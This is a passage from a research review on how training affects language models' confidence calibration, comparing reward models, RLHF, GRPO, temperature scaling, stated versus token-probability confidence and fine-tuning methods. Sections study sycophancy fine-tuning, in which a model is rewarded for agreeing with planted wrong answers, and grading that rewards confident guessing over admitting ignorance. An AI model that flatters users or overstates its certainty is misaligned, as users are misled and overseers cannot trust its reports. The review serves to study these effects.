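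ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) adds an "overconfidence gap" (mean confidence minus accuracy) and describes severe overconfidence as inherent to post-training that optimizes only for capability. But this gap shrinks when accuracy rises, even if confidence stays the same, so a fair comparison needs to report mean confidence, accuracy and AUROC separately.

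Developers of the largest models currently publish measurements of accuracy but not calibration. The position paper on calibration as a criterion reviewed public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety results but none on calibration. The evidence on how training changes confidence therefore comes mostly from open models with three to eight billion parameters.

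### Reward models that prefer high confidence

RLHF could raise stated confidence directly if the reward model gives higher scores to responses that sound sure. Leng and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a random number to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was originally preferred or rejected. They also scored the rejected response above the preferred one much more often when the rejected response had a high number and the preferred one a low number than when neither had a number.

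It is reasonable for confidence to raise the score of a good response, but not of a bad one. The test is limited because RewardBench's rejected responses can differ from the preferred ones in length and tone as well as correctness, and because a number at the end of a response is not the same as confident wording throughout. But the test does isolate the effect of the number, which comparing finished models can't do.

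Leng and colleagues propose two remedies for use with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. One further trains the reward model on responses with random confidence numbers, so that it scores high confidence above low confidence for preferred responses and the reverse for rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence statement, obtains a score r̂ for the bare response, and compares this with a running average Δ of recent scores. If the model's stated confidence is s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

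r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

A response that scores one point above average gains another point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states no confidence.

The table gives results for Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, without writing out its reasoning. The "accuracy + ECE" column equals the model's mean stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that mean.

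| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.937 | 0.582 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.997 | 0.511 |
| Same, with corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.891 | 0.557 |
| Same, with corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.816 | 0.584 |

Ordinary PPO hardly changed confidence in Leng and colleagues' experiments. They summarise its effect as worse calibration, and two ready-made models they examined did express confidence near the top of the scale more often after RLHF. But ordinary PPO lowered Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six tests, each with and without written reasoning. Mistral-7B's ECE changed by less than 0.015 on the mathematics, science and common-sense tests.

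The middle row is better evidence for the mechanism. In this run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a request for confidence, so the biased reward model could score the confidence the model stated. Stated confidence apparently rose to almost 100%, and AUROC fell close to chance. Correcting the reward reversed the inflation and left accuracy almost unchanged. The corrected models did about as well as ordinary PPO on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation (8.05 and 7.87, against 8.00).

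Neither remedy raised AUROC on this test above its level before RLHF, so confidence was no more informative than it had been. The corrected calculation isn't a proper score either. Its reward is linear in s, so it is highest when the model states full confidence in answers expected to score above average and zero confidence in the rest. Maximizing this reward would therefore not be expected to produce the low ECE in the last row. The incentive to improve answers also depends on stated confidence. If Δ is fixed, each extra point of r̂ adds 2s to the reward, so a better answer adds little when confidence is low, as with the combined Brier reward.

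### Fine-tuning for sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If people prefer agreement, a reward model can learn to reward it, which might damage calibration as well as answers. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea by training Qwen3-8B with a reward designed to encourage sycophancy. Each question came with a planted wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. For comparison, Sahoo trained a second copy on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers and left a third copy unchanged.

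Sahoo then tested all three models on 1,000 MMLU questions, taking the probability of the most likely option letter as confidence. The unchanged model had an ECE of 0.097 and an accuracy of 55.6%, the neutral control 0.099 and 53.9%, and the model trained with the sycophantic reward 0.103 and 54.9%. The 95% intervals for ECE overlap almost completely, and the difference between the sycophantic and unchanged models was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the test does not show the "collapse" in the paper's title.

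Sahoo also applied a fitted correction to each model's option probabilities. After the correction, ECE was 0.060 for the unchanged model, 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for the neutral control. Sahoo stresses that the sycophantic model's ECE was higher than the control's, but the unchanged model's was the highest, so these figures don't suggest lasting damage from sycophancy.

The null result has several possible explanations. Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, since before training it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Three prompts are weak evidence, but if the reward barely changed the model's behaviour, a calibration test would have little to detect. Sahoo also describes the starting model as raw pretrained weights but attributes its resistance to instruction tuning. If it was instruction-tuned, that earlier training may already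 have changed its calibration. Finally, the reward favoured confident words while the test measured token probability, so stated confidence could have risen sharply without affecting these figures.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to how developers grade answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is, because even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores 0. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found right-or-wrong grading in nine. The exception, WildBench, gives some credit for "I don't know", although it may still score it below a fair response that contains a hallucination.

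Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They explain this kind of overconfidence by the incentives that benchmarks create. When a benchmark scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know, so developers who optimise for the benchmark favour the guesser. Kalai and colleagues did not run a training experiment to measure how much overconfidence this accounts for.

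One proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question, give one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Because the question states the target, the same model can do well under both strict and lenient targets.

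This argument explains confident guesses better than inflated percentages. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't score a percentage written next to the answer, so a model could guess every time and honestly write "5%" without losing a point. Training on such grading would have to raise the percentage indirectly, for example by teaching the model a generally assertive style. Because "I don't know" replaces the answer, a model that learns to abstain more often necessarily changes its answers, but it can learn to write "5%" without changing them.

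### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

Ma and colleagues found that RLVR can raise confidence on questions with fixed answers. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) instead studied a task where the outcome is random and the model's answer is a probability. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, and used the logarithmic score of its prediction as the reward. This score is proper, so an ideal training algorithm should produce calibrated predictions.

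Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produced poorly calibrated predictions. On genes the model hadn't seen in training, its expected calibration error was 0.29, while PPO and another standard algorithm, RLOO, had errors of 0.04 or below. Accuracy, counting any prediction above 50% as a "yes", was 67% or 68% in every case. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed predictions to the ends of the available scale, giving 99% for events with a true chance above one half and 1% for the rest.

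Bereket and Leskovec traced the problem to how GRPO scales the advantage. It divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without this division, ECE fell to 0.036.

A simplified version of their analysis shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has probability p and all the model's sampled predictions are close to q. A prediction that is higher by a small amount ε gains about ε/q if the event happens and loses about ε/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected change is

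ε[p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)],

which is zero when q equals p, so the model has no incentive to move away from the true probability. But the spread of rewards in the group is also proportional to 1/q when the event happens and to 1/(1 − q) when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread cancels these factors, which makes the gain and the loss equally large, and the expected change becomes proportional to 2p − 1. For an event with a 70% chance, this is positive whatever the current prediction is, so training keeps pushing the prediction upwards. The same cancellation happens with the Brier score.

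This bias depends on every prediction in a group being scored against the same outcome. When a model states confidence in its own answers, a group often contains both right and wrong answers, so the division may have a different effect. Even so, the experiment shows that a proper reward does not guarantee calibration if the algorithm distorts that reward.

### Whether better answers require overconfidence

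Comparing a model before and after training tests only one recipe, which changes answers and confidence together. The comparison can show that training aimed at answers also changes confidence by default, as happened with GPT-4. To find out whether this link is unavoidable, researchers have to compare confidence across recipes that produce similarly good answers.

The gene experiment is one such comparison, because removing a single division cut ECE to about an eighth at equal accuracy. Leng and colleagues' corrected rewards are another. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) provides a further test by comparing supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on identical data from seven benchmarks, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. GRPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. Qwen's developers had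 used GRPO as the model's last training step, so the supervised result suggests that overconfidence from reinforcement learning can be reversed. However, the training data included tasks in which the model evaluated its own answers, so the training was partly for confidence as well as for answers.

Given these experiments, training a model to give better answers probably doesn't have to make it overconfident. They are weaker evidence about whether training can change a model's confidence without changing its answers, because they compare overall accuracy rather than individual answers.

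## Temperature scaling, token probabilities and stated confidence compared

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to change a confidence figure without changing the answer, and it requires no training. A program divides all the logits the model has already computed by one number and reports the new probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this corrected much of the overconfidence in many image and text classifiers. The method separates the reported figure from the answer only because the figure is computed outside the model.

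### How temperature scaling works

If a model gives option i the logit zᵢ, the option's probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

Suppose three options have logits of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2.5, they are 60.6%, 27.2% and 12.2%. The first option stays on top because temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which preserves their order.

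Guo and colleagues chose T using a separate set of questions with known answers, keeping the network's weights fixed. They picked the T that gave the lowest average log loss on the correct answers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that at this T, the average loss equals the loss we would expect if the rescaled probabilities were the true ones. An overconfident model has a higher loss than it would if its probabilities were true, and raising T closes the gap. The fit can fail when the set of questions is small. If the model's top answer happens to be right every time, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes the probability of the top answer to any question toward 1.

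One image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165 on a test with 100 categories, and scaling with a single temperature reduced this to 0.013. A more flexible correction, which mixes the logits of all categories, raised the original error to 0.255 because it had far too many parameters for the fitting set. This correction can also change the top answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the top answer.

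Temperature is also a sampling setting, and changing it does change answers. A model that samples from the three options above picks the first one 87% of the time at a temperature of 1 but 61% of the time at 2.5. If the first option is right, the model's accuracy falls by 26 points. Temperature scaling avoids this because the program uses 2.5 only to compute the reported figure and leaves the sampling setting unchanged.

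The guarantee about the top answer also applies only to a single choice, such as an option letter. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A (60%) or token B (40%). B is a complete answer, while A can continue in two ways, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The most likely complete answer therefore starts with A, at 54%. Applying a temperature of 2.5 at each step lowers its probability to 38% and raises B's to 46%. B is now the most likely answer, although greedy decoding would still produce the one that starts with A.

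### When rescaling keeps the ranking

A correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence can't change AUROC. Temperature scaling can change that order, because the probability of the top option also depends on the logits of all the other options.

| Logits | Top option at temperature 1 | Top option at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2 | 79% | 53% |
| 4, 3, −10 | 73% | 60% |

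The top option has two weak rivals in the first question and one strong rival in the second. Raising the temperature increases the weight of weak rivals proportionally more. When it goes from 1 to 2.5, the combined weight of the two weak rivals relative to the top option rises from 0.27 to 0.90, while the strong rival's rises from 0.37 to 0.67. The model is more confident about the first question before rescaling and about the second afterwards, so AUROC can rise or fall even though neither answer has changed. If each question has only two options, confidence depends on a single difference between logits, and rescaling never changes which question has the higher confidence.

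### One temperature for an RLHF model

Kadavath and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The probabilities it gave to answer options looked very badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three separate evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the model's distribution. Kadavath and colleagues point to a similar pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where an RLHF model scored much like an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature.

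They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair. For example, a single temperature can't correct errors in opposite directions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report from a preregistered study that models are overconfident on average and most overconfident on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. If token probabilities follow this pattern, a higher temperature would reduce the overconfidence on hard tests but worsen the underconfidence on easy ones.

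Temperature scaling therefore shows independence only in the weakest sense, because it changes the reported number without changing the answers or the model. If the model wrote "95%" when asked for its confidence before the correction, it will still write "95%" afterwards. The corrected number also contains no evidence beyond the logits that produced the answer.

### Stated confidence looked better in 2023

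Users of a chat model usually see its words and not its logits, so it matters whether its stated confidence is reliable. The best-known early comparison is *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), who tested five RLHF-trained models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). To measure stated confidence, they asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Several companies didn't provide token probabilities, so for comparison the researchers sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one. They call this share the model's probability, but it measures output consistency.

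The table shows their results for two models. The last two columns give the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where coverage is the share of answers kept when the least confident ones are dropped first. Higher values are better. This measure is different from AUROC.

| Model and questions | ECE, consistency | ECE, stated | Area, consistency | Area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
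| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.820 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.462 | 0.622 |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| Llama-2, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.707 | 0.648 |
| Llama-2, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.407 | 0.502 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in every row. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped further, and cut GPT-4's ECE on SciQ to 0.056. On TriviaQA and SciQ, Llama-2's stated confidence was closer to its success rate but less useful for deciding which answers to keep. When Claude 1 was asked for one guess, its stated confidence had a higher ECE than consistency did on two of the three datasets.

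Tian and colleagues also tried temperature scaling on the consistency figures, which often left large errors (0.334 for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA). When all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is exactly 100%, and no temperature can lower it, so these errors don't show that the models' token probabilities couldn't be corrected. The two methods also used different prompts and could produce different answers to the same question, so differences in their results may come from the answers as well as the confidence measure.

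### Later results are less favourable

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, repeated the method of asking for several guesses with two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. Token probability did better than stated confidence on both measures for both models. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.338 and an AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.263 and 0.800 for the probability of its answer's tokens. The difference was larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.535 and 0.566 with stated confidence and 0.098 and 0.773 with token probability. The questions were harder than those in the 2023 study, which probably explains part of the reversal.

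A second problem is that confidence crowds near the top of the scale. Wang and Stengel-Eskin studied this with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, using P(True), which they count as verbalized confidence although the model doesn't write out a number. In a third of answer pairs, both answers had the same score. So many wrong answers had top scores that any cutoff that kept a useful share of the right answers also let through at least 24% of the wrong ones. Written percentages crowd in the same way, for example in the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested.

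Crowding can make a model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers add up to more than 100%. A model that knows nothing about an actor might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that models are more likely to accept a claim they have little information about because it appears in the prompt. To correct for this, they have the model generate rival answers, ask for its confidence in each one separately and divide the original confidence by the total. In the birth-year example, 60% becomes 50%. On TriviaQA, this division cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. Averaging the result with output consistency brought ECE to 0.097 and AUROC to 0.879. The rise in AUROC shows that the method does more than shrink the confidence figures, because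 asking about other answers gathers new evidence.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured models' confidence in all four options of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by asking about each one in turn. When they presented each option as the model's own answer, the four confidences added up to an average of 198% to 315%, depending on how they asked. Only one option in four is right, so a total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% against a success rate of 25%, and ECE must be at least 0.54.

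The probabilities of the four option letters add up to about 100%, so they average about 25%, which is also the share of options that are correct. In all six instruction-tuned open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested in chat format, the option probabilities had a lower ECE (0.11 to 0.42) than stated percentages (0.41 to 0.71). Some of that advantage comes from scoring all four options instead of only the one the model chose.

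### How much depends on the measurement

Kim and Kang held each answer and its stated confidence fixed while varying how they measured token probability and correctness, which avoided the problem of changing answers. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, higher than token probability measured after a bare question but lower than token probability measured after the prompt that produced the answer. Using the original prompt instead of the bare question raised the AUROC of token probability in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

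The ECE results are harder to interpret because the average ECE of token probability was almost the same in the two contexts (0.309 and 0.308), but for opposite reasons. After a bare question, token probabilities were usually too low, and after the original prompt they were always too high on average. Which context had the lower ECE therefore depended on how hard the questions were. The original prompt usually had the lower ECE where a model got more than half of its answers right, but never where it got fewer than half right.

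The table shows how much each measurement choice changed the difference between the ECE of stated confidence and the ECE of token probability. For comparison, the average size of that difference after a bare question was 0.304.

| Choice that changed | Token probability read after a bare question | Token probability read after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer (one context to the other) | 0.287 | 0.287 |
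| Rule for marking an answer correct | 0.181 | 0.005 |
| Way of combining token probabilities | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Formula for estimating ECE | 0.005 to 0.027 | 0.004 to 0.010 |

The text before the answer mattered most, and the instruction in that text mattered more than the layout. Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply shifted the difference by only 0.031, while adding an instruction to give a short guess shifted it by 0.175. Changing from a bare question to the original prompt reversed which measure had the lower ECE in eight of the 20 combinations, by a margin too large to be explained by chance.

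The marking rule affects the comparison most when one measure is below accuracy and the other is above it. Suppose accuracy is 50%, token probability averages 20% and stated confidence averages 90%, so the two measures are off by 30 and 40 points. A stricter rule that lowers accuracy to 40% leaves them off by 20 and 50 points, and the gap between their errors grows from 10 points to 30. If token probability instead averages 75%, both measures are above accuracy, so the stricter rule adds 10 points to each error and the gap stays the same. A researcher could change which measure appears better calibrated by marking the same answers more strictly.

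These experiments used short answers, and most of the models had seven to nine billion parameters, although the effect of context also appeared in models with up to 72 billion. When the models chose from lettered options, the effect was smaller and did not change which measure had the better AUROC.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model is rating. Chat systems mark which text comes from the user and which from the model, so researchers can place the same answer in either role. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put an MMLU option in the model's reply instead of the user's message, the average stated percentage rose by 18 points. P(True) rose by 16 points, and confidence on a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high" rose by 27. In GPT-5.2, the three measures rose by 11, 8 and 22 points.

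The researchers supplied all four options in turn, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. The effect therefore can't come only from models choosing answers they already rate highly. But the two prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the introductory instruction changed too. Wording may account for some of the increase, given how strongly instructions affected token probability in Kim and Kang's results.

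Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This lowered ECE, and it might be an easy improvement for anyone who can't retrain the model. However, lowering an overconfident model's confidence in all its answers tends to reduce ECE anyway, and they don't report whether AUROC improved. One hint that it might have is that confidence fell especially far for a group of wrong options, which got up to 60% as the model's own answer and almost none as the user's.

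A related effect appears in token probabilities. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or replaced with "xx". They calculated confidence from the two options' logits, using a fitted temperature of 3.3. When the first answer was hidden and the model received no advice, average confidence matched the expected level almost exactly. When the answer was visible, confidence was 21 points too high, and the model never changed its answer.

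In a task with an obvious solution, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. It also gave too much weight to criticism. When another model supposedly disagreed and the first answer was hidden, confidence fell 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, whereas agreement raised it by roughly the right amount. The same readout can therefore be too high or too low for the same answer, depending on the rest of the conversation.

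Kim and Kang found a weaker preference when models weren't told who had written an answer. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. This could be because the model agreed with the content, not because it recognized the answer as its own. Spelling had a larger effect. The standard form of a correct trivia answer got 11.4 points more confidence than a listed alternative, while a correct answer got only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

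### What a divergence between readouts shows

If a model stated its token probability, or always stated a figure 20 points lower, stated confidence and token probability would have the same AUROC. Kim and Kang's figures differ in both contexts, so neither token measurement is just a shifted version of stated confidence. This doesn't show that stated confidence draws on separate information about correctness, because coarse rounding can also change AUROC. Suppose two right answers have token probabilities of 95% and 85%, two wrong ones have 75% and 65%, and the model writes "90%" for all four. Token probability then has an AUROC of 1, while stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.5. A better test is whether stated confidence helps to predict correctness when we already know the token probability.

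Token probability measures how likely a model is to write certain words in a certain context, so it can't be assumed to be the model's real confidence, with stated confidence a distorted report of it. As Kadavath and colleagues note, a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which lowers the probability of each even if the model has no doubt about who was president. The context matters just as much, and Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* does point out one advantage of token probability, which is that it exists without anyone asking the model for it.

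We also can't identify the real confidence by asking which readout best predicts correctness. A separate network trained to mark the model's answers might predict it better than either readout, but that network's output would not be the model's confidence. We could instead ask which readout predicts what the model does, but different readouts may predict different behaviour. In the latitude experiment, the model changed its answer less often when its first choice had a higher token probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to it. If so, which readout to use depends on whether we want to know if an answer is right or if the model will stick to it.

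In training experiments, a change in stated confidence is therefore not evidence of a change in token probability, or vice versa. Researchers also need to use the same preceding text when they measure token probability before and after training. Otherwise, a model that has only learned a new reply format could appear to have gained or lost confidence.

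## Training confidence while the answers are held fixed

Temperature scaling that adjusts only the reported confidence figure can't affect a model's answers. Getting the model itself to write a better figure requires training, usually supervised fine-tuning on examples of the figure it should have written. Lin, Hilton and Evans did this in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They gave all questions of the same type the same target, based on how often the model got that type right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues trained models to predict whether their own answers were correct.

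Later experiments vary in how strictly they hold the answers fixed. The strictest use separate weights for confidence. Others change weights that also produce the answers, but score only the confidence figure. The loosest train the whole reply, including the answer.

### Separate weights for confidence

Damani and colleagues kept the answers completely fixed by training a second model to judge them, and Ni and colleagues did so by training a small network on the first model's internal activity. LoRA can do the same with fewer resources, because a program can switch the added weights, called an adapter, on and off. If the model answers with the adapter off and estimates its confidence with the adapter on, every possible answer keeps exactly the probability it had before training.

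Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained adapters of this kind for ten open models. They used multiple-choice questions, so a model's chance of answering correctly was the probability it gave to the right option. They trained an adapter and a probe to predict this probability from the question and its options, before the model answered.

The original model's accuracy could not change, because its weights stayed frozen. But with the adapter on, the network could no longer answer questions, because nothing in the training rewarded answering. The adapter had to be switched off to get the original answers. The method also doesn't produce stated confidence, since the probe computes a number from the network's activity and the model writes nothing.

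In *ORCE*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) train the confidence that a model states in words. The model first generates an answer. Training then treats the question and answer as fixed text and adjusts only the confidence that follows. The researchers sample several completions to estimate how likely each response is to be right, then use reinforcement learning to reward higher stated confidence for responses with higher estimates. The reward depends on the order of the confidence figures, so it targets discrimination directly. They measured accuracy and report that training "largely" preserved it. A small change would be unsurprising if the same weights also produce new answers.

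### Scoring only the confidence figure

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example response. A developer can instead apply the loss only to the confidence figure, much as the masks in reinforcement learning do. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, designed a loss for this purpose. The model answers a question and starts to state its confidence as a percentage. A program then reads the logits for the figures 0 to 100 and converts them into probabilities q₀ to q₁₀₀ that add up to one. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

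ℓ = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its percentage at random from these probabilities. Since the expected Brier score rises with the distance between the stated percentage and the answer's chance p of being right, the expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the percentage closest to p. For example, when p is 0.5, a model that writes 0% half the time and 100% the other half has an average loss of 0.5, while one that always writes 50% has a loss of 0.25.

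This loss needs only one graded answer per question. It also adjusts the probability of every percentage, including those the model never writes. Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the percentages the model samples, so a model that nearly always writes 95% gets little feedback on 40%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this problem by using supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to change how often the model writes each percentage.

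Like a masked reward, the loss gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, so the remaining risk comes from shared weights.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041, and its average ECE across five datasets, four of which were not used in training, fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from an average of 0.378 to 0.287, and its ECE on the GSM8K mathematics problems barely changed. The paper's main comparison uses ECE and AUROC, neither of which measures whether the answers stayed the same, and leaves accuracy to an appendix.

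### Confidence labels that changed the reasoning

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, give the strongest evidence that training on only the confidence figure can still change the answers. They took about 750 training problems from GSM8K, had a model solve each one ten times, and used the share of correct solutions as the target confidence. They asked the model for its confidence after it had written its reasoning and answer. In the main runs, the loss covered only the confidence figure and the tags around it, not the reasoning or the answer.

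Both nevertheless changed. The table shows accuracy and average reply length in tokens for the two models, on GSM8K and on two tests not used in training.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.7% | 71.3% | 227 | 289 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% | 56.6% | 417 | 559 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% | 69.5% | 211 | 293 |
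| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% | 69.6% | 250 | 292 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% | 56.4% | 445 | 478 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% | 56.8% | 106 | 115 |

On GSM8K, the trained Llama model checked its own work in 20% of its replies, with phrases such as "recalculate", compared with under 1.5% before training. Its replies were longest where its stated confidence was lowest, at nearly five times the untrained model's average length.

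Some of the smaller accuracy gains could be due to chance, such as Qwen's gain of seven questions out of 500 on MATH-500. But accuracy and length rose in all six comparisons, and Llama got 77 more MATH-500 questions right.

A control experiment suggests that the content of the labels matters. When Jang and colleagues trained Llama on random confidence labels instead, its accuracy on GSM8K was 69.2% and its average response length was 239 tokens, both close to the values before training. Learning to write a confidence figure therefore explains little of the change in accuracy and length. Training on random labels still cut ECE from 0.207 to about 0.11, although the labels contained no information about which answers were right.

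The position of the request also mattered. When it came before the reasoning, training reduced accuracy below the untrained model's, and did so sharply unless a penalty kept the reasoning and answers close to the original model's. When the request came after the answer, training worked without the penalty. Jang and colleagues conclude that the later request doesn't interfere with the model's reasoning, but their own results show that it does, although the interference happened to help.

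Jang and colleagues don't establish why the reasoning changed. Learning to predict errors may have strengthened internal signals of doubt, and these then affected the tokens the model chose while reasoning too. The training changed the answers even though it never scored them. The researchers used LoRA, so they could have kept the original answers by switching the adapter on only for the confidence figure, but that would also have removed the gain in accuracy.

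### Training the answer as well

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on whole replies containing an answer and a confidence figure. To limit changes to the answers, they used each model's own most common answer out of ten samples as the target, whether or not it was right. For the confidence target, they counted how many of the ten samples agreed and looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement. In one example, agreement in eight of the ten samples corresponds to a confidence of 35%. They added a little random noise so that the model would not memorise a few fixed values.

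The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini before and after training.

| Training questions | Test questions | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 30% → 33% |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 21% → 21% |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 49% → 50% |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 0.38 | 21% → 6% |

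The errors before training are larger than they would be on ordinary questions, because Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed. Removing them roughly halved GPT-4.1-mini's measured accuracy on GSM8K. The comparison before and after training is still fair, since it uses the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues describe accuracy as very similar before and after training, which is true of most comparisons but not the one in the last row. After training on trivia, GPT-4.1-mini lost more than two thirds of its accuracy on mathematics problems, although its confidence improved on both measures. Checking accuracy only on trivia would not have revealed this loss. Llama-3.1-70B lost only three points in the same comparison. Ten passes over 800 trivia questions may have been too many for the smaller model, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this.

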